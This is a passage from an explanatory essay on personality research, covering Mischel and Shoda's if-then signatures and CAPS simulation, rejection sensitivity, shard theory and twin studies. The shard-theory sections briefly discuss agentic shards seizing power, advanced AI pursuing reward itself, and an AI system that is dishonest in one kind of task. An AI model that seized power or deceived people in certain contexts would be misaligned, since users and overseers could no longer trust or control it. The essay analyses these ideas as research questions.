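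There is also little evidence about individual signatures outside Western countries. For *Cultural differences in the personality triad*, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues surveyed 15,221 people from 61 countries and one further region, but each participant described only one situation. The data can therefore show whether situations and behaviour are linked in similar ways around the world, but not how any one person's behaviour changes from one situation to another.

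### How well established signatures are

There is good evidence that if-then signatures exist. Observers found stable patterns in children's behaviour, and adults' reports show lasting differences in how they react that their trait scores don't capture. These two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain both. But a few weeks of data can't establish a person's signature as a fixed set of rules, because adults' if-then patterns are measured unreliably with the usual number of reports and change considerably even after correction for error.

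The practical value of these patterns is less certain. Beckmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which employees who became more conscientious when their tasks required it tended to perform better, while those whose conscientiousness simply varied a lot tended to perform worse. If the result holds when effort is measured by supervisors' observations as well as employees' own reports, it would be a good answer to Funder, because employers would have a reason to care about when someone works hard as well as how hard they work overall.

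## The cognitive-affective model and its computer simulation

An if-then signature describes what someone does in each situation but not why. In 1995 Mischel and Shoda proposed an explanation, the cognitive-affective personality system (CAPS). They suggested that each person has a network of thoughts and feelings, and that different situations activate different parts of it. The connections in this network stay the same across situations, so behaviour varies in a regular way.

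### Five kinds of unit

Mischel had listed most of the model's components in 1973: how people interpret events, what they expect, what they value, what they can do, and how they plan and control their behaviour. He took these from research on thinking, learning and motivation because he didn't want to start from everyday trait words.

The 1995 paper sorts the ingredients, now called units, into five kinds. The examples below use Mischel and Shoda's case of a patient waiting for medical test results, although they don't mention the patient's goal.

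| Kind of unit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | Ways of categorising oneself, other people and events | "This is a threat to my health" |
| Expectancies and beliefs | Beliefs about the world, one's own abilities and what will follow from an action | "I can't control this" |
| Affects | Feelings, including bodily reactions | Anxiety |
| Goals and values | Outcomes the person wants or wants to avoid, and long-term projects | Staying healthy |
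| Competencies and self-regulatory plans | What the person can do, and strategies for managing actions and feelings | Ways of bracing for bad news |

Mischel's 1973 model had no separate category for feelings. Mischel and Shoda added one because research had since shown that emotions strongly affect how people process information, and that they can arise almost instantly and outside awareness. The bigger change was linking thoughts and feelings in a network, so two people might hold the same beliefs and have the same fears but differ in which belief sets off which fear.

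### From situation to behaviour

The patient notices certain features of the situation, which activate the thought that his health is in danger and make him anxious. Anxiety makes him look for further signs of danger, and finding them reactivates the thought. The sense of threat activates the belief that he can't control what happens, which makes him more anxious and leads him to expect bad news. Anxiety and pessimism together activate defensive plans, which produce his behaviour. Many of these steps happen at the same time.

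Connections can also be inhibitory, so that one active unit makes another less active. A second patient might have a strong connection from the thought of danger to the belief that doctors can treat most things, and that belief might dampen her anxiety. She would notice the same things in the same waiting room but behave quite differently. People also differ in how easily each unit becomes active. For example, some readily take an ambiguous remark as an insult.

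Mischel and Shoda use an example of two irritable people to show how this produces signatures. One gets irritated when she thinks others are ignoring her, and the other when people tell him personal stories. In a place where people rarely start conversations, she will be irritable and he won't. Where people chat constantly, it will be the other way round.

Funder wonders whether describing people by their if-then patterns reinvents the behaviourism of John Watson, who explained behaviour as learned responses to stimuli. CAPS differs from behaviourism because the trigger is the situation as the person interprets it. If someone spills milk on an adolescent in a cafeteria queue, the adolescent may see it as an accident or as teasing, and only the second interpretation activates his responses to teasing. Triggers can also be internal, such as a sad mood, a memory or an imagined argument.

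Mischel's research on delayed rewards gives some experimental support for the importance of interpretation. Four-year-olds found it extremely hard to wait for pretzels when they thought about the crunchy, salty taste, but they could wait easily when they thought of the pretzels as little logs.

People also help create the situations they face. At a summer camp, one child may attract praise, teasing and warnings all day, while another is mostly left alone. In a couple, each partner's behaviour is part of the other's situation. Mischel describes later simulations in which pairs of such networks interacted. Each simulated person's thoughts and feelings depended on the pairing and couldn't be predicted by averaging the two personalities.

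Mischel and Shoda attribute the connections to a person's learning history and to biological influences such as temperament. An irritable infant and a placid one may learn different things from the same parents. The theory therefore implies that genes and upbringing affect the shape of a person's profile as well as its elevation. Major life events, biological changes or therapy can also change the connections. Mischel and Shoda doubt that merely encouraging a patient to express anger at authority figures will help, since it may strengthen the connection between authority and anger.

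### The 1995 simulation

To check that a network of this kind would produce stable signatures, Mischel and Shoda programmed a very simple version and simulated 100 people. Each person had four units representing thoughts and feelings, and a fifth representing friendly behaviour. Each situation contained exactly two of six possible features, which gives 15 situations.

The simulated people differed only in the strengths of their connections. Each person had 24 connections from the six features to the four units, and four more from those units to friendly behaviour. The program drew all 28 strengths at random from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, then kept them fixed.

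In each situation, the program added up the inputs to each of the four units. A unit became active if its total was positive and stayed inactive if it was negative. The program then added up the effects of the active units on friendliness. Mischel and Shoda published all the connection strengths for one simulated person, so we can follow the calculation. This is Person 1 in the situation that contains features 2 and 3:

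| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from feature 2 | −0.06 | −0.62 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Input from feature 3 | 0.31 | −0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Active? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on friendliness if active | 0.20 | −0.56 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

Units 1, 3 and 4 are active, so friendliness is 0.20 + 1.07 + 0.55 = 1.82. In the situation with features 5 and 6, only units 2 and 4 are active. Their effects almost cancel, so friendliness is −0.01. Person 1 is very friendly in one situation and neutral in the other, although none of the connections has changed.

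Real behaviour also varies for reasons no one can identify, so the program added a random amount to each result, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Mischel and Shoda ran every simulated person through the 15 situations twice and correlated each person's two profiles to measure their stability. The correlation averaged 0.66 and was above 0.20 for 90 of the 100 people.

The 0.66 depends on how much randomness the programmers chose to add, as Mischel and Shoda acknowledge. If we repeat the calculation for Person 1 in all 15 situations, friendliness has a variance of 0.435 before any randomness. The random part has a variance of 0.3², or 0.09, so we should expect a profile stability of

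0.435 / (0.435 + 0.09) = 0.83,

which is the figure that Mischel and Shoda report for this person. Doubling the standard deviation of the random part would lower it to about 0.55. The simulation therefore shows that such a network can produce stable profiles, but its average can't be checked against the 0.47 that Shoda and colleagues found for verbal aggression at the real camp.

### Differences in level without a trait

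The simulated people also differed in how friendly they were on average across the 15 situations, even though no unit in the program stood for a general tendency to be friendly. This is the simulation's most important result for the person-situation debate. Trait theorists had good evidence that people's average behaviour differs reliably, and the simulation shows that such differences can arise without each person having more or less of some inner quality. Whole trait theory later took a similar approach.

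Person 1, for example, has an average friendliness of 0.95 before the random part is added. The average for the whole simulated population should be close to zero, because connections are as likely to be negative as positive. Much of the difference comes from unit 4, which is active in 14 of the 15 situations and adds 0.55 each time. Unit 4 works much like a trait, though nobody designed it as one, because it is nearly always active and always raises friendliness.

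The size of these differences also depends partly on how the program treats inactive units. Mischel and Shoda report only that the average cross-situational correlation was positive. From their rules, we can work out that it should be about 0.50, much higher than the 0.14 that Newcomb found among boys at camp. Even behavior in two situations with no features in common should correlate at about 0.42. An inactive unit counts as zero, so each unit contributes half of its effect on average, whatever the situation. Someone whose units have mostly positive effects will therefore tend to be friendly everywhere. If an inactive unit counted as −1 instead, the average correlation would fall to about 0.17. Mischel and Shoda found essentially the same overall results with different rules for adding up inputs and activating units, and the correlation would still be positive with this change, but it would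 be two thirds smaller even though the choice between 0 and −1 has no obvious psychological meaning.

The simulation is therefore good evidence that stable average differences can arise without a trait unit. It can't show that real people lack one, since a program with an added friendliness unit could produce similar profiles.

### Rejection sensitivity

Mischel and Shoda left the units in their general diagram blank so that researchers could fill them in for particular kinds of behaviour. The psychologists Geraldine Downey and Scott Feldman did this for people who anxiously expect rejection, readily see it and overreact to it. In Mischel and Shoda's account, a man with this pattern sees his partner paying attention to someone else and thinks "she doesn't love me". The thought activates anger, anxiety and an expectation that she will leave, and these activate controlling behaviour. His behaviour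 may eventually drive her away and confirm his expectation. Many people with this pattern experienced violence or rejection in childhood.

The same man may be unusually tender at the start of a relationship, or when he is about to lose his partner. Mischel writes that rejection-sensitive people may be no angrier than others overall.

Downey and Feldman (1996) measured this expectation in *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships* by giving 584 students a questionnaire about 18 situations, such as asking a friend for a big favour. Students rated from 1 to 6 how anxious they would be about the answer and how likely the other person would be to accept. The score for each situation is the anxiety rating × (7 − the acceptance rating). A student with an anxiety rating of 5 scores 25 if they think acceptance unlikely (2), but only 5 if they are confident of it (6). A student's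 overall score is the average over the 18 situations, and scores taken four months apart correlated at 0.78.

This is aggregation, the method that Mischel said hides what is distinctive about a person. The questionnaire's reported reliability of 0.83 implies, by the Spearman-Brown formula, that answers about two different situations correlated at only about 0.21 on average. That is close to the correlation of 0.23 between Hartshorne and May's different tests of honesty. So in practice, Downey and Feldman measured rejection sensitivity much as other psychologists measure traits, though only in situations where someone might say no.

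They then tested 47 of the students in an experiment. Each student had a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex and expected a second one. The stranger was secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter then told some students, without giving a reason, that the stranger did not want to continue. She told the others that there wasn't enough time. Students rated their mood before the conversation and after the news.

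Students with higher rejection-sensitivity scores felt more rejected when the stranger had apparently chosen to stop, but not when time had run out. For each extra point on the questionnaire, feelings of rejection changed by about 0.06 points more in the first group than in the second, on a scale from 0 to 3. That amounts to about 0.4 points between a student one standard deviation below average and a student one standard deviation above. The scores did not significantly predict changes in anxiety, anger or depression. Afterwards, one rejection-sensitive student reported worrying that "I had bored him", while a less sensitive student thought the stranger might have been in a rush.

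The experiment supports the proposed connection between expecting rejection and seeing it, because everyone in the first group heard the same news. But each student heard only one version, so the results can't show whether any of them has a stable if-then signature.

Evidence from daily life is less favourable. Richter, Kouri and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection in romantic relationships*, followed 149 couples expecting their first child. Four times a day for a week, both partners reported their feelings and whether they had felt rejected or mistreated or had found their partner distant. The researchers registered their study while still collecting data. They expected rejection-sensitive people to feel worse after such moments and to take longer to recover, but found no evidence for either.

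These findings don't directly contradict the experiment. Richter and colleagues studied moments that people already perceived as negative, whereas Downey and Feldman tested whether people would see rejection in an ambiguous event. Perhaps rejection-sensitive people see rejection more often but don't feel it more strongly when they do. That would be consistent with the model's connection between ambiguous events and perceived rejection, but count against its connection between perceived rejection and overreaction. The couples had also been together for nearly seven years on average, and Richter and colleagues suggest testing people with higher rejection sensitivity.

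### What would count against CAPS

A researcher can explain the disappointing result in many ways within CAPS. Rejection-sensitive partners might suppress their feelings, or have self-regulatory skills that protect them. Mischel cites evidence that highly rejection-sensitive people with good self-control avoid many of the expected problems. Each explanation is reasonable and testable, but a theory with so many possible units and connections can accommodate almost any single finding.

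The theory does make at least one general prediction that could have failed, which is that people's profiles should recur if their networks are stable. An average profile stability of zero at the summer camp would have counted against it. Mischel and Shoda expect no stable pattern in situations that don't matter to people, so they could have replied that the situations chosen didn't matter to the children. But that reply would have been less convincing here, because the researchers had based the situations on how children and staff described particular campers.

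Stable profiles are also weak evidence for this particular mechanism, because a simple list giving one habitual response for each situation would produce them too. Each simulated person has 28 connection strengths and only 15 situations to respond in, so someone could reproduce many different profiles by adjusting the strengths afterwards. CAPS also doesn't specify how stable signatures should be compared with overall levels. Funder cites a 2008 study by Fournier and colleagues in which stability was about 0.30 for signatures and 0.80 for levels, but CAPS would have been equally compatible with the reverse.

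The philosopher Christian Miller makes a related criticism in *Does the CAPS Model Improve Our Understanding of Personality and Character?* He argues that the model restates platitudes of everyday psychology in technical language, and that research on it supports them. Most of us already knew that people act on their beliefs, feelings and goals, and that these depend on how they see a situation. The criticism is fair for the general model but less so for the work on rejection sensitivity, because Richter and colleagues couldn't have predicted their result from common sense.

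Mischel answers that CAPS is a "meta-theory", a framework meant to help researchers ask how the parts of a personality work together. Specific models such as rejection sensitivity make the predictions that can fail. This is a reasonable defence, but if failed predictions count only against the specific models, successful ones give CAPS itself little support.

Mischel also proposed a much harder test. Researchers would measure the connections in a person's network, using methods such as priming, in which they briefly activate one idea and see which others come to mind more easily. They would then simulate that network on a computer and use the simulation to predict part of the person's signature. If the predictions were no better than those from a trait questionnaire, that would be evidence against the theory, or at least against the way researchers had measured the connections.

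In *The Dynamics of Affect*, Brown (2017) simulated a different account, reinforcement sensitivity theory, which traces personality to differences in the brain systems that respond to reward and threat. Brown wrote that no earlier simulation of that theory or related ones had modelled real data in any detail. Brown simulated three published studies, and the median correlation between the simulated effects and the real ones was 0.73. Matching known results is easier than predicting new ones, but it is a more demanding test than Mischel and Shoda used, because their 100 simulated people had no real counterparts.

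## Shard theory's values compared with if-then signatures

Mischel and Shoda attributed the connections in a person's network to learning and temperament, but they didn't describe step by step how any connection forms. Shard theory is mostly about how such connections form. In a September 2022 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, Pope and Turner describe how simple rewards could build values that depend on context. Their main example is a baby who learns to want juice.

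### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain. The first is that genes lay out the main regions of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but most of its circuits begin with roughly random local connections and learn what to do. The second is that the brain constantly predicts its next input and corrects its mistakes, which gradually produces a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what leads to what. The third is that the brain learns from reward. Genetically fixed circuits respond to events such as the taste of sugar during hunger, and reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it, making them more likely in similar contexts.

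Together, these assumptions limit what genes can do. A child's concept of a friend, or of death, forms through learning, and presumably in a slightly different place in every brain. Genes can't specify where either concept will be, so they can't directly make a person love friends or fear death. They can specify a detector for sugar on the tongue, but people have to learn values that involve concepts like these. Many attitudes are partly heritable, so genes must influence them, but they could do so indirectly, for instance by affecting how quickly different brain regions learn.

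### From a reflex to a bid

At first the baby has no useful world model. Someone puts a pouch of apple juice in front of her, she happens to grab it and drink, and the sugar triggers reward. Reward strengthens the reaction that led to it, so she acquires a reflex to reach for a pouch if one is in the middle of her view. This is already an if-then rule, but a very narrow one, because the reflex doesn't fire if the pouch is behind her.

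Later, her world model can represent a pouch that she can't see. One day she turns round when there is juice behind her, sees the pouch, and reaches for it by the old reflex. Reward now strengthens turning round as well as reaching, especially turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. After many repetitions, a belief about where the juice is can set off the whole sequence.

The last step is planning. The baby learns rules such as making a movement if she predicts it will bring juice into view. She also likes friendly adults, and if she kept turning back and forth between an adult and the juice she would reach neither, so reward strengthens a planning process that settles on one course of action. Pope and Turner call each set of learned reactions' influence on this planner a "bid". When the juice reactions are active, they make the baby more likely to adopt plans that lead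 to juice, because reward strengthened them when they did this before. "Bid" is a metaphor, and the theory doesn't specify how strong each bid is or how the brain combines them.

Together, these juice-related influences make up a shard, and each component, such as the original grabbing reflex, is a subshard. The juice shard steers the baby towards juice rather than towards reward itself, because reward strengthened computations about juice pouches, and she could get a drink without thinking about her reward circuits. An adult who likes juice therefore isn't particularly inclined to let a surgeon stimulate those circuits with a wire, and might even refuse because it would mean drinking less juice.

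In shard theory, "context" means mental context. A circuit responds to signals from other parts of the brain, which depend on thoughts and memories as well as on what is happening outside. A woman who walks past the same bakery twice, once thinking about her sister's birthday and once about her cholesterol, is in two different contexts. Pope and Turner expect each shard to be most active in the contexts in which reward strengthened it. They think most shards pursue an outcome only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does, and are not subagents, or small agents inside the person with their own goals and plans.

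Some shards may be much more sophisticated. LessWrong's reference entry *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, describes advanced shards as if they negotiated with each other, and suggests that this might explain weakness of will. The theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with something like bargaining agents, but offers little explanation of how one develops into the other. Critics have objected that this moves the original puzzle, how a collection of rules of thumb becomes a rational agent, inside the agent's head. Turner has agreed that the gap is substantial.

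Pope and Turner define a shard as the contextually activated computations that result from similar past reinforcement events. This definition also depends heavily on what counts as similar. Suppose the baby gets apple juice from her mother in the kitchen and orange juice from her grandfather in the car. She has one juice shard if these events are similar and two if they aren't. Funder raised the same difficulty about narrow traits when he asked how many kinds of dominance Mary has. The definition in LessWrong's entry avoids this problem because it describes shards as contextually activated computations that steer behaviour, without mentioning past rewards. But it is so broad that it would include almost any part of a brain that affects behaviour in some contexts but not others.

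A note published with *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* proposes a more exact definition of a shard for artificial networks. When a network learns from reward, the strengths of its connections shift slightly. Researchers would record many of these shifts, use an algorithm to find recurring patterns, and call each pattern a shard. Two rewards would count as similar if they changed the network in similar ways. The note describes these choices as somewhat arbitrary and leaves the experiment to others. The recordings would be enormous because each shift contains one number for every connection. However, a 2025 finding that reward training changes only a small part of a language model gives some hope that a few patterns would be enough. Nobody could use this procedure on a child, so the number of shards in a person remains a matter of judgement.

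### Obedience and nearby strangers

Pope and Turner use shard theory to explain why most of Milgram's participants obeyed the experimenter. They suggest that almost everyone learns shards for obedience and cooperation, perhaps because parents and teachers rewarded them for doing as they were told. Being in a room with an authority figure resembles those occasions, so it activates the shards strongly.

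This fits the much lower obedience when the orders came by telephone. It also fits the lower obedience when the victim was close, if seeing someone in pain activates shards for helping. But these results were decades old when Pope and Turner wrote, and almost any explanation that combines authority with sympathy fits them.

The shard explanation adds a claim about each participant's past. If shards are most active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened them, giving orders by telephone should weaken obedience less in a courier who has earned a living for years by following radio instructions than in a shop assistant whose manager always gives orders in person. This dependence on work history doesn't obviously follow from the common-sense view that distant orders are weaker. Past rewards would also have to explain why 35 per cent of Milgram's participants refused to give the final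 shock, and any such explanation is guesswork unless someone measures those rewards.

Pope and Turner give a similar explanation of why people who would rescue a drowning stranger in front of them often do little for strangers far away. We mostly learn to care about others face to face, where helping someone can bring a smile or thanks. A child drowning nearby resembles those occasions much more than a statistic in a charity's annual report does. This explanation differs somewhat from saying that people consider distant lives less important. A man who ignores the report might give generously after meeting a refugee, because the meeting activates a value that the statistic didn't.

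The theory also offers an explanation of why people avoid temptation. Someone who cares about their health may take a longer route home to avoid passing a sweet shop, because they expect that seeing sweets would make them want some. If they ranked health above sweets in every context, they could walk past the shop. In shard theory, the detour makes sense because a shard that influences planning can keep the person out of contexts that would activate a competing shard.

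### Shard theory and CAPS side by side

Mischel and Shoda also held that people help to create the situations they meet, and the two theories are similar in several other ways.

| | CAPS | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes active | Thoughts, feelings, goals and plans | Computations that influence decisions |
| What triggers it | The situation as the person interprets it, and other active units | The signals that reach a circuit, including those from thoughts and memories |
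| How it is learned | Through experience and biological influences such as temperament, with no single rule | Through reward, which strengthens the computations that led to it, alongside a world model learned by prediction |
| Whether it plans | Plans are one kind of unit in the network | Shards influence a planner, but most do no planning themselves |
| One agent or differences between people | Describes one person's system, but the main evidence compares people | Describes how one agent, human or artificial, acquires values |
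| What it predicts | Each person has a stable profile with its own elevation and shape | Values depend on past rewards and have most influence in contexts like those in which the rewards came |

The two theories are most alike in their accounts of what triggers behaviour. Mischel and Shoda note that a person's internal state is never exactly the same on two occasions, even if they meet the same person in the same office, so an observer who knows only the external situation can never predict their behaviour perfectly. Pope and Turner make nearly the same point about a single circuit in their definition of context.

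They also warn against looking for each unit in its own place in the brain, since two thoughts might be different patterns of activity in the same neurons. Likewise, a network could have a juice shard, in the sense that its choices about juice follow a stable, context-dependent pattern, even if no separate group of connections produces that pattern.

The two theories differ most clearly in how they describe learning. CAPS is compatible with almost any origin for a connection. The anxious patient in Mischel and Shoda's example might have learned to fear test results from one bad experience or from a parent's stories, or he might have been a nervous child. In shard theory, reward is the main influence on values, which makes the theory easier to prove wrong and more useful if it is right. But unlike CAPS, shard theory has no separate category for feelings.

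Reward may not be enough to explain how people learn values. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, and found that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which people and animals learn responses to particular cues. But ErisApprentice argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local. This might matter to psychologists because, in Mischel's experiments, children who imagined pretzels as little logs immediately found it much easier to wait, without first being rewarded for doing so. Pope and Turner could plausibly reply that the new thought changed the mental context and made the pretzel shard less active. But the shard's activity would then depend on how the child chose to think, and the theory would need to explain that choice.

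Shard theory might explain how a CAPS network forms. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some children to be praised for helping adults and others for helping peers, then later compare the shapes of their if-then profiles. If shard theory is right, the first group should become relatively more helpful towards adults. But this prediction also follows from Hartshorne and May's idea that habits carry over between situations with shared elements. Horstmann and colleagues' finding that people behave more consistently across more equivalent situations fits all three accounts.

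### What rank order can show about one agent

The low correlations that began the person-situation debate concern the rank order of people in a group, whereas shard theory concerns what happens inside one agent. If an artificial network behaved honestly in one context and dishonestly in another, a thousand copies of it would all behave alike, apart from chance. The copies would have no lasting differences, so there would be no meaningful rank order to correlate, even though each copy's behaviour would depend completely on context.

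Low correlations between behaviour in different situations don't prove that values are context-bound, because luck and mood can also lower them. Suppose each person has one level of honesty that applies in every situation, but luck and mood affect each act so strongly that this level accounts for only 15 per cent of the variance. Acts in two different situations will correlate at 0.15, and so will two acts in the same situation. To use Newcomb's average of 0.14 as evidence, a supporter of shard theory would first have to show that the boys behaved much more consistently when the same situation recurred.

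Stable signatures are better evidence because they show that an individual's pattern returns, but they cover only part of what shard theory tries to explain. The camp study used standardised scores to exclude any effect a situation had on all the children. If all the children had learned to whine to adults and never to each other, their profiles for whining would be flat, even though each child had a strongly context-bound habit. Pope and Turner's explanation of Milgram is about such a shared pattern. Evidence about shared patterns has to come from how average behaviour changes with the situation, and nobody in the debate denied that it changes.

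Signatures and rank order have one firm connection. According to Mischel and Shoda, stable individual patterns of variation limit cross-situational consistency. If habits specific to one kind of situation account for 30 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, the correlation between different kinds of situation can't exceed 0.70, even without any chance variation. Strong signatures therefore imply lower correlations, but we can't infer signatures from low correlations, because chance lowers them too.

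### General tendencies in an agent made of shards

Epstein and Fleeson showed that people's average behaviour is very stable. This is compatible with context-triggered values, because the CAPS simulation produced stable averages without any unit for general friendliness. But stable averages are evidence against a stronger claim that some readers might infer from shard theory, that an agent whose values depend on context has no general tendencies.

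"Contextually activated" means only that a shard needs a trigger, which could be rare or almost always present. In one simulated person, a single unit was active in 14 of 15 situations and worked much like a trait. A shard for seeking other people's approval might do the same, since approval is available nearly whenever other people are around. We would describe someone with a strong shard of this kind as eager to please, and expect them to be that way at work, at home and on holiday.

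Shard theory also gives reasons to expect values to become more general with experience. The baby's interest in juice began with a pouch in front of her and later extended to juice she only believed was there. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces the nine theses from Lawrence Chan's 2022 summary of the theory. One is that "agentic" shards, which pursue a goal strategically across many contexts, will seize power.

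The detour round the sweet shop shows how this could happen. Each time someone avoids the shop, the shard for health gets its way and the shard for sweets misses a chance of reward. In a toy version, each shard has a strength, and the chance of following it is proportional to *e* raised to that strength. If two shards are equally strong, the person follows each half of the time. If the health shard becomes stronger by 3 and the other stays the same, the person follows the health shard

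1 / (1 + *e*⁻³) ≈ 95 per cent

of the time. Friends who knew nothing about shards would say that this person is health-conscious, and they would be right nearly everywhere.

A contributor to that discussion thinks this development limits the theory's usefulness. They consider shard theory a fairly good description of how people usually behave and how current language models make decisions, but "dangerously incomplete" as a model of people and of more advanced AI. Greater intelligence and reflection might turn a collection of shards into a system that pursues one goal, or a few, in every context. Such a system might also learn to pursue reward itself, which the juice example suggests simpler agents don't do. Another participant asks whether shard theory is meant to hold after the agentic shards take over. If the theory describes only an early stage, an agent's context-bound values today are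 weak evidence that it will still have them after more training.

*Broad Picture of Human Values* goes further in the same direction. It uses shard theory to argue that a single deep value, connected with human flourishing, stays the same across lives and cultures, even though people's behaviour and stated preferences can change almost without limit. The stability of people's averages is little evidence for such a value, because Epstein and Fleeson found lasting differences between people, and a value that everyone shares would not produce those differences.

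Averages can also hide how an agent's behaviour varies between situations. Suppose testers give an AI system 20 kinds of task and find that it is honest 95 per cent of the time. It might be honest 95 per cent of the time in every kind of task, or always honest in 19 kinds and never in the twentieth. The average predicts overall honesty equally well in both cases, provided the mix of tasks stays the same. But a company that buys the system for the twentieth kind of task would want to know which case applies.

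### Mapping values by context

To make such predictions, testers would need a map of the agent's values and the contexts in which each is active. Research on contingencies suggests that such a map would be hard to make for a person. Kuper and colleagues' measurements had an average reliability of only 0.47. Even after correction for error, people's contingencies changed enough that a map made this month might be a poor guide to what distinguishes someone next month.

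The reliability figure is less discouraging for the study of a single agent than it looks, because reliability depends on how much people differ from each other. Suppose that people's extraversion rises by 0.50 on average for each point a situation is friendlier than usual. If their true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 0.106, the reliability is

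0.10² / (0.10² + 0.106²) ≈ 0.47.

We could be almost certain that Rosa and Daniel both become more extraverted in friendlier company, since the typical error is only about a fifth of the average slope, but we couldn't tell with any confidence whose slope is steeper. For shard theory, knowing the direction of each person's response is often enough.

Even so, the number of observations needed grows quickly with the number of contexts. Estimating how often someone chooses the honest option in one context to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes up to 96 observations. Twenty contexts would require 1,920, or just over a year of reporting five times a day. Shards may also respond to combinations of features, such as being tired and having an audience. Twenty features make 190 pairs, which would require 18,240 observations. Collecting these at five a day would take ten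 years, and the person would change in that time.

AI systems are easier to study in this respect because researchers can run one thousands of times and return it to the same starting state after each run. They would still have to choose the right contexts. The camp researchers could learn from children and staff which situations mattered, but a human tester may not think of the distinctions that matter to an artificial network. The mental context also depends on what is happening inside the network. A tester controls only the input, but can record the network's internal activity in full.

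### Old ideas under new names

A frequent complaint about shard theory is that its true claims were already known. One LessWrong reviewer thought that most of the theory was at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true parts were original. Most of them, the reviewer said, had appeared in research on predictive processing or in older models that describe the mind as a group of interacting agents. The reviewer found the newer claims, such as those about what genes can't specify, somewhat confused. The new vocabulary also made it harder for AI researchers to find the existing work and for outsiders to contribute.

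Another critic denied that shard theory was a theory, arguing that it mainly restates the common assumption that artificial networks are collections of heuristics, or rules of thumb. The critic added that shard theory's supporters had neglected the most interesting possibility, that heuristics combine into increasingly purposeful agents, an idea the critic traced to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*.

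Turner replied that people who talk about heuristics usually imagine many separate, shallow rules. Shard theory describes rules that connect with each other and gradually build up intelligence, and it focuses especially on the order in which they form. Turner also complained that some people who said they had always known the theory didn't seem to understand it.

Another defence of the theory comes from a reader who pointed out that neuroscientists describe decisions in the lamprey, a primitive fish, in almost the same terms. Different regions of its brain send competing signals for actions such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest one through. The reader thought that Pope and Turner had reached this idea independently, and that this made the theory more likely to be right. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, because Pope and Turner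 had borrowed much of their picture of the brain from neuroscience, where competition between possible actions is a natural idea to arrive at.

The charge that shard theory is unoriginal is mostly fair when applied to context, since Mischel and Shoda had published their model 27 years earlier and had already counted moods and memories as triggers. It is less fair to the theory's account of how values form, because CAPS contains nothing like the claim that reward builds values directed at things in the world and not at reward itself. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) presents the whole project as an attempt to explain how the rewards a learner receives, and when it receives them, determine its values. Who first described context-dependent behaviour would hardly matter if researchers could predict an agent's values from its rewards before observing those values.

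So far, shard theory excludes very little. Turner said the best way to test it was to attack its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't learn from reward, or that evolution built most human values into specialised parts of the brain. Different reward histories could produce many different sets of values, so an unusual value wouldn't refute the theory. Other supporters reply that "a shard made me do it" can't explain everything, because every shard needs a suitable history of reward. That reply works only if someone can check the history, which is rarely possible with people but easier with an artificial network, whose designers can record every reward it receives.

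Researchers now seem to argue less about shard theory. In *d0themath's shortform*, a forum user recalls that soon after ChatGPT became popular, people compared the theory with many rival accounts of language models. The user says those conversations have mostly stopped, though perhaps only in their own circles. Turner had already tired of the arguments and moved on to experiments, including one on a network trained to solve mazes.

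## Twin studies and long-term follow-ups

Shard theory holds that people learn their values through reward, but identical twins tend to have more similar values than fraternal twins. In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such findings to argue that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Twin studies also matter for the older dispute about traits, because a trait that is partly genetic and lasts for decades is hard to dismiss as something observers imagine.

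### How twin studies estimate heritability

Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people in a particular population that comes from genetic differences. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the extra similarity probably comes from their genes.

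Suppose extraversion scores correlate at 0.50 between identical twins and at 0.30 between fraternal twins. The identical twins' correlation reflects the full effect of genes plus the effect of a shared home. The fraternal twins' correlation reflects half the effect of genes plus the same effect of a shared home. Subtracting one from the other removes the home and leaves half the effect of genes, so we double the difference to get the heritability:

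2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40

The shared home accounts for the other 0.10 of the identical twins' correlation. The remaining half of the variance comes from experiences the twins don't share, chance and measurement error.

This calculation assumes that a shared home makes both kinds of twins equally similar. If people treat identical twins more alike, and this adds 0.05 to their correlation, the formula overstates heritability by 0.10. It also assumes that the effects of genes add up. Some genes may matter only in combination, and fraternal twins often don't inherit the same combination. With correlations of 0.45 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, the formula gives a heritability of 0.60, which is too high because identical twins share all their genes and still correlate at only 0.45. Personality scores often show this pattern, with identical twins more than twice as similar as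 fraternal twins.

### Estimates for traits and values

Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, put the heritability of personality traits at about 30 to 60 per cent in twin and family studies, and report that growing up in the same home typically does not make people's personalities more alike. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis by Vukasović and Bratko, covering more than 100,000 people, that estimated heritability at about 40 per cent. According to *The genetics of neuroticism*, Vukasović and Bratko found 47 per cent in twin studies but 22 per cent in family and adoption studies, and attributed the gap to genes that work in combination.

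Researchers can now also look for genetic effects directly in DNA. The common variants they measure account for only about 10 per cent of the differences between people in a typical trait, partly because this method misses rare variants and combinations. Scores based on DNA predict an individual's personality even less well. In *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, they explained 1 to 3 per cent of the variance in each of the Big Five.

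DNA studies offer a good check on whether the genetic effects are real. Each child randomly inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene, so comparing siblings is like running an experiment. Schwaba and colleagues report that for the Big Five, genetic effects among siblings closely match those among unrelated people, so differences in upbringing are unlikely to explain the effects.

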